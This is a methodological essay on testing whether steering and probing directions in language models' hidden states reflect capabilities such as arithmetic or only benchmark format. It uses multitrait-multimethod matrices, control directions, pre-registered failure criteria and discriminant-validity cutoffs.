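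The second direction is a better test. It was the difference between the base and post-trained versions of Qwen3 4B, both given a step-by-step prompt. The researchers estimated it on the MATH benchmark, transferred it to the base version of Qwen3 14B and tested it on four other maths benchmarks.

| Benchmark | Qwen3 14B base | With the direction from 4B | Qwen3 4B base | With the direction from 14B |
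|---|---|---|---|---|
| AGIEval Math | 61.1% | 71.3% | 52.3% | 49.5% |
| DeepMind Math | 78.8% | 82.4% | 71.3% | 72.9% |
| Minerva Math | 34.7% | 39.2% | 27.5% | 25.7% |
| OlympiadBench | 29.0% | 36.3% | 19.7% | 20.8% |

The larger model gained on all four benchmarks, by 6.4 points on average. In the opposite direction, two scores rose and two fell.

Formatting is unlikely to explain the larger model's gains, because Balasubramanian and colleagues rarely saw format errors above 7 billion parameters. Longer solutions are harder to rule out as an explanation. Among correct solutions, the text before the final answer usually got longer with steering, except on Minerva Math, where the 14B model still gained 4.5 points. Because only correct solutions were measured, the added length could also come from the steered model solving harder problems that need more steps.

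Steered answers also began with a narrower range of phrases, and the wrong ones contained less repetition, so some of the gain may come from breaking out of loops. With poorly chosen settings for the reasoning direction, a steered model answered English questions in Chinese. The main results cover only mathematics, so they are evidence of convergence across benchmarks but not of discrimination between capabilities.

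None of these experiments fully rules out length and format as explanations. An experiment could do so by allowing no written reasoning and measuring the probability of the correct answer directly after the question. Mehrafarin and Konstas came close by prompting for only the answer, and the average direction for each task then produced no gain. Some gains from a general direction may therefore depend on the model being free to write more.

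### Controls for an intervention

A random direction should have the same length as the real one, and the researcher should apply it at the same layer and token positions in every cell of the matrix. One random direction is not enough, because the number of random directions limits how small the *p*-value can be. The smallest possible *p*-value is 1/21, or 0.048, with 20 random directions, as in the inconclusive steering test by Sahoo and colleagues, and 0.01 with 99.

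Ordinary random directions can be too weak a control here, as they can be for erasure. For ablation, a researcher can again match the random subspace to the real one by variance. For steering, she can shuffle the prompts' labels, fit a direction to the shuffled labels and rescale it to the length of the real direction.

The most direct control for benchmark style is a direction for format alone. A researcher can build one from paired versions of each problem, as for erasure, and steer with it at the same strength as the arithmetic direction. If it improves free-answer arithmetic as much as the arithmetic direction does, she can't attribute the gain to arithmetic.

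Unrelated tasks show how much general damage an intervention does. The matrix includes logic and recall for this purpose, but they share some demands with arithmetic, so she should add a less related measure, such as translation or the model's error in predicting ordinary text. For every task, she should report the share of readable answers and the answer length with and without the intervention.

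She also needs to choose the steering strength once, on separate items, and use it in every cell. Balasubramanian and colleagues tuned the strength and other settings of their reasoning direction separately for each model and benchmark. Such tuning is reasonable for getting the best performance, but in an intervention matrix it could cause a difference between two cells.

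## What would count as failure

A researcher who looks for an arithmetic direction can choose among dozens of layers, several token positions and many ways of fitting a probe. If she decides which results matter only after seeing them all, she will probably find some combination that seems to work. She can prevent this by writing down, before she computes any correlations, which results would make her give up the claim.

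Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, fixed such rules before studying directions for truthfulness and sentiment. One rule covered directions that seemed to steer a model better than the difference between the class averages, which is the usual choice. The improvement counted only if it was at least 10% on data not used to choose the direction and its 95% confidence interval excluded zero. The 10% minimum rules out trivial gains, and the interval requirement makes it less likely that a gain due to chance is counted.

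### Fixing the conclusions in advance

A multitrait-multimethod matrix can have rules of the same kind. Let *C* be the average correlation between directions for the same capability in different formats, *F* the average for different capabilities in the same format, and *N* the average for directions that share neither. In the invented matrix that passed, these were 0.60, 0.35 and 0.20. Applied to these averages, Campbell and Fiske's first three requirements are that *C* should be clearly above zero, above *N* and above *F*.

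| Result | Conclusion it allows | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| No agreement across benchmarks: *C* is near zero, although each direction is reliable | The directions do not measure a common capability | Whether the fault lies with the directions, the benchmarks or the idea of a single capability |
| Agreement only within a shared format: *F* is well above *C* | A direction from one benchmark mostly tracks how that benchmark asks its questions | Whether an average over many formats would track the capability |
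| All capabilities agree equally: *C*, *F* and *N* are about the same | The directions track something general, such as difficulty | Whether the model also represents the capabilities separately |
| A text-only classifier agrees across benchmarks as well as the directions do | Wording is enough to explain the agreement | Whether the model represents more than the wording |
| Agreement without causal effect: steering and ablation do no more than their controls | The hidden states contain the information | Whether the model uses it through another direction |
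| A design that cannot decide: capability and benchmark always change together, the directions are unreliable, or the confidence intervals include both success and failure | None | The whole question |

The researcher should first check whether the design can distinguish capability from benchmark style. The experiment by Sahoo and colleagues could not, because it used only one benchmark per reasoning type.

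She should also be slow to conclude that a direction has no causal effect. Sadeghi and Becker built a series of directions ranging from a near-optimal linear classifier to the difference between class averages. They compared steering effects at strengths that disturbed the model's predictions on neutral text equally. In 59 of 60 combinations of layer, model and concept, the directions that steered best were at least as close to the difference between averages as the directions that classified best. If steering with a probe's weights does nothing, the researcher should try the difference between averages before concluding that the model does not use the information.

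Simulated data can show whether the rules work. *Everyone Was Right* (2026), a study of how language models represent words, generated artificial representations with known components and analyzed them the same way as the real ones. In 6,300 runs with no interaction in the data, the analysis wrongly detected one 5% of the time. In 900 runs where an interaction made up 3% of the total squared length, the analysis detected it every time, with a median estimate of 3.2%. The researcher could build artificial hidden states from a capability part, a format part and noise, and check whether her rules give the right verdict for each mixture.

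### A matrix dominated by format

The invented matrix below covers arithmetic (A), logical inference (L) and factual recall (F), each in multiple-choice (1) and free-answer (2) format. As before, bold marks the same capability in different formats, and parentheses mark reliabilities.

| | A1 | L1 | F1 | A2 | L2 | F2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | (.86) | | | | | |
| L1 | .66 | (.84) | | | | |
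| F1 | .64 | .65 | (.85) | | | |
| A2 | **.32** | .18 | .12 | (.87) | | |
| L2 | .17 | **.28** | .16 | .67 | (.83) | |
| F2 | .13 | .14 | **.30** | .64 | .64 | (.85) |

Here *C* is 0.30, *F* is 0.65 and *N* is 0.15. Sharing a format therefore raises the correlation by about 0.50, and sharing a capability raises it by only 0.15.

Real matrices can look like this. Campbell and Fiske reproduce results from a 1937 study of rats, in which hunger and thirst correlated at 0.87 when both were measured with an activity wheel. Hunger measured with the wheel correlated at only 0.48 with hunger measured in an obstruction box. The wheel's reliabilities were 0.83 for hunger and 0.92 for thirst, so the correlation between the two drives, corrected for unreliability, is 0.87/√(0.83 × 0.92), or almost exactly 1, which means the wheel measurements did not distinguish hunger from thirst.

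No single direction in the invented matrix can be used as a measure of arithmetic, but the model may still have a common representation of arithmetic. Each bold value is higher than every correlation in its row and column between directions that share neither capability nor format, so the directions share something that depends on the capability.

Averaging over formats could make that common part more prominent. Suppose the researcher standardises the scores and averages those of *k* arithmetic directions, each from a different format. By the Spearman–Brown formula, two such averages, built from separate sets of formats, would correlate at

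*kC* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*C*).

The arithmetic average would correlate with a logic average built from the same formats at

(*F* + (*k* − 1)*N*) / (1 + (*k* − 1)*C*).

With three formats in each average, these values are 0.56 and 0.59, so format still outweighs capability. With four, they are 0.63 and 0.58, so the averages meet the requirement that the single directions did not meet. The calculation assumes that new formats behave like the two in the matrix, and checking it would take eight formats in all.

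### A matrix dominated by a general factor

Now suppose that every correlation lies between 0.57 and 0.63, and *C*, *F* and *N* are all about 0.60. *C* is the same as in the passing matrix, so a researcher who had compared only arithmetic directions with each other would have reported a success.

This matrix rules out the claim that the directions are specific to their capabilities, but it doesn't identify what they share. Difficulty is one candidate, but shared neutral prompts or large differences between the benchmarks' average scores could also have created the agreement. Even if the researcher rules out the last two, the model may represent arithmetic and logic separately, in directions her method did not find.

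If the reliabilities average 0.85, about a quarter of each direction's variance (0.85 − 0.60) is stable but shared with no other direction. That variance must be specific to one combination of capability and format, because an effect of either alone would have raised *C* or *F* above *N*. If the reliabilities were only 0.60, there would be no such stable variance, and the six directions would be noisy copies of a single direction.

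### Four things that can fail

Campbell and Fiske suggest three explanations for why two methods of measuring a trait might disagree. Both methods may be inadequate, one of them may measure something else, or the trait may be "not a functional unity". For hidden states, the problem could be the direction, the benchmark, the definition of the capability, or the assumption that a capability is one direction.

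The direction is the easiest thing to check. If two halves of a benchmark give different directions, the researcher has too few items or a poor fitting method, and she has learned nothing yet about the capability. A stable direction can also come from the wrong layer or token position. *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* (2025) compared several kinds of truth probe and found that binary probes trained only on the last token performed worse and generalised less well. If a different layer or fitting method restores the agreement, including on new items, the original direction caused the failure.

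A faulty benchmark usually stands out from the others. If four of five arithmetic benchmarks give similar directions and the fifth agrees with none of them, high correlations between the fifth and the logic directions would suggest that it measures logic instead. The benchmark may also lack what Bean and colleagues call content validity, meaning that its tasks don't represent all the important aspects of what it is supposed to measure.

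A capability's definition can fail by being redundant. If directions for "reasoning" and "problem solving" agree almost perfectly in every format, they may be two names for one capability. Rönkkö and Cho (2022), in *An Updated Guideline for Assessing Discriminant Validity*, advise researchers to suspect such redundancy first, then check the statistical model, and only then collect different data. Their example of the need for different data is a study of only blond men and dark-haired women, which can't separate the effects of hair colour and gender. Using one benchmark per capability causes the same aliasing.

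A definition can also be too broad. *What Does MMLU Actually Measure?* (2026), an audit of a widely used exam benchmark, points out that a statistical model that assigns each language model a single ability can't detect whether that ability combines several separable ones.

Finally, the capability may be real and well defined but occupy more than one direction. Suppose a model represents arithmetic in a plane, where one benchmark gives the direction (1, 0) and another gives (0, 1). The two sets of scores could be uncorrelated even though both directions lie in the same plane. Comparing subspaces instead of single directions, with logic and style subspaces as controls, would reveal the shared plane.

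### When one capability is several skills

Low agreement can also arise without any fault in the measurement. Suppose a word problem requires reading the text, choosing an operation and calculating, while a long sum requires calculating and keeping track of carried digits. Let the demands for these four skills vary independently and equally across the pool, and let each direction's score be the exact sum of the demands its benchmark involves. The directions then have one skill in common, out of three and two, so they correlate at

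1 / √(3 × 2) = 0.41.

There is no noise here and no effect of format, yet the correlation is far below 1.

This explanation will often be plausible, since most benchmark makers say they are measuring a combination of abilities. Sakhawat and colleagues also cite evidence that language models with the same overall score can differ greatly in narrower abilities. But the explanation could excuse any negative result, because a researcher can always propose another skill.

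To make the explanation based on skills testable, the researcher has to list the skills and the benchmarks that require them before she sees the correlations. In the example, she could add a benchmark where the only task is to identify which operation a problem requires. That task involves reading and choosing, so its direction should correlate at 2/√(2 × 3) = 0.82 with the one from word problems and at zero with the one from sums. If she gives the new items the same format as the sums, an explanation based on format predicts a stronger correlation with sums than with word problems.

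Each skill must also pass the test that the whole capability failed. Directions for calculating should be similar across formats, and more similar to each other than to directions for reading in the same format. Ablating the calculating direction should harm performance on both sums and word problems, but not the model's choice of operation.

If the skills fail as well, she could divide them again, but each division weakens the claim. Once every benchmark has its own skill, skills predict the same correlations as benchmark styles, and nothing remains of the original claim. If she thought of the division after seeing the results, she needs new benchmarks to test it, because she will have chosen skills that fit the old ones.

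### Fixed cutoffs and their critics

Psychologists and management researchers have argued for decades about how high the correlation between two supposedly different measures can be before they no longer count as different. Rönkkö and Cho correct the correlation for measurement error, then classify the upper end of its 95% confidence interval.

| Upper limit of the corrected correlation | Classification |
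|---|---|
| Below 0.8 | No problem |
| 0.8 to below 0.9 | Marginal problem |
| 0.9 to below 1 | Moderate problem |
| 1 or above | Severe problem |

They took these boundaries from practice. Researchers seldom object to correlations below 0.8 and nearly always object to those above 0.9, but disagree about the ones in between. One team accepted self-esteem and optimism as distinct at 0.83, while another criticised the overlap between grit and conscientiousness at 0.84.

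Two directions that are identical apart from noise, with reliabilities of 0.80 and 0.75, would have an observed correlation of only about 0.77. Without the correction for error, they would pass the test because this is below the 0.8 cutoff.

Rönkkö and Cho warn against applying their boundaries mechanically. For example, a thermometer that works only above freezing and one that works only below it both measure temperature, but the correlation between their readings is only about 0.45 in absolute value. Directions from an easy and a hard arithmetic benchmark could disagree for the same reason if each distinguishes items only within its own range of difficulty.

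Pieters, Baumgartner and Pieters (2025), in *Improving the Discriminant Validation of Multi-Item Scales*, object to any fixed correlation cutoff below 1. They list proposals from 0.70 to 0.95 and argue that the choice is arbitrary, which tempts researchers to pick whichever suits their results. Simulations don't help, because their designers must first decide which correlations are acceptable. In one well-known simulation, the researchers assumed that 0.75 was acceptable and 0.90 was not, and then recommended a cutoff of 0.85.

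Pieters and colleagues prefer two other standards. The first is that the correlation should be below 1, because two distinct constructs can't be perfectly correlated. They admit this is lenient. In their simulations, the confidence interval included 1 only when the correlation was above about 0.92 with 100 people, 0.96 with 500 and 0.98 with 1,000. The second is that the correlation should be below the square root of each measure's reliability, so that a construct has more in common with its own measure than with another construct. They recommend reporting the distance from each standard with a bootstrap confidence interval, computed by repeating the analysis on resampled data.

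Neither standard suits hidden states well. A researcher can easily score 100,000 items, and with that many, almost any correlation below 1 will differ significantly from 1. Reliability also rises as she fits her directions on more items, which pushes the second standard towards 1.

More seriously, both failing matrices would pass these criteria. With reliabilities of 0.85, the average correlation between capabilities that share a format is 0.65/0.85 = 0.76 in the matrix dominated by format, and about 0.71 in the one dominated by a general factor. Both are below 0.8 and well below √0.85 = 0.92. The criteria test whether two measures differ, but not whether capability causes the difference. In the matrix dominated by format, arithmetic and logic directions differ, but arithmetic directions from two formats differ far more.

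For hidden states, a better rule would therefore use the gap *C* − *F*, calculated from correlations corrected for reliability. The researcher could require the whole 95% confidence interval for this gap to lie above a minimum such as 0.10. The claim fails if the whole interval is below the minimum, and the result is inconclusive if the interval includes it.

A minimum of 0.10 is as arbitrary as any other cutoff, so she should also report the gap and its interval. Sadeghi and Becker's study shows why. They moved probes and steering directions from one model to another. They counted a direction as strongly shared if it kept at least 80% of the performance of the target model's own direction, and weakly shared if it kept less than 50%, thresholds they describe as round values. Nine of the twelve comparisons were inconclusive by these rules, yet in eleven of the twelve the steering direction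 lost more of its effect than the probe did. Reporting only the verdicts would have hidden this tendency. The evidence for it is weaker than eleven out of twelve suggests, because all the comparisons involve the same three models.

### Why more items do not settle the question

The precision of *C* − *F* depends mainly on the number of benchmarks, as it does for the gap between two capabilities' average scores. Suppose the researcher makes several independent comparisons, each giving one estimate of *C* − *F*. Each comparison uses two arithmetic benchmarks in different formats and a logic benchmark that shares a format with one of them. Suppose also that the true *C* − *F* varies between comparisons with a standard deviation of 0.20, because some formats affect the hidden states more than others. With 1,000 items per comparison, sampling error has a standard deviation of about 0.03. The total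 standard deviation is √(0.20² + 0.03²) = 0.202, so almost all the uncertainty comes from the choice of benchmarks.

| Independent comparisons | 95% interval with 1,000 items each | 95% interval with unlimited items |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | ±0.50 | ±0.50 |
| 5 | ±0.25 | ±0.25 |
| 10 | ±0.14 | ±0.14 |
| 20 | ±0.09 | ±0.09 |

These intervals use the *t* distribution because the variation between comparisons has to be estimated from the same few results. The gap in the passing matrix was 0.25. If the comparisons averaged that, the interval would extend well past zero with three comparisons and slightly past it with five.

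If the researcher resampled only the items, she would be treating the benchmarks as fixed, so the interval for three comparisons would be about fifteen times narrower, at about ±0.03.

Even if three comparisons all favoured capability, that would be weak evidence that capability has a stronger effect than format. If the two effects were equally strong, each comparison would be as likely to favour one as the other, and all three would favour capability 1 time in 8. With five comparisons, the chance would be 1 in 32.

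Comparisons that share material provide less evidence than independent ones. If the results of ten comparisons correlate with each other at 0.3, because the benchmarks share questions or one model wrote them all, they provide only as much evidence as 10/(1 + 9 × 0.3) = 2.7 independent comparisons.
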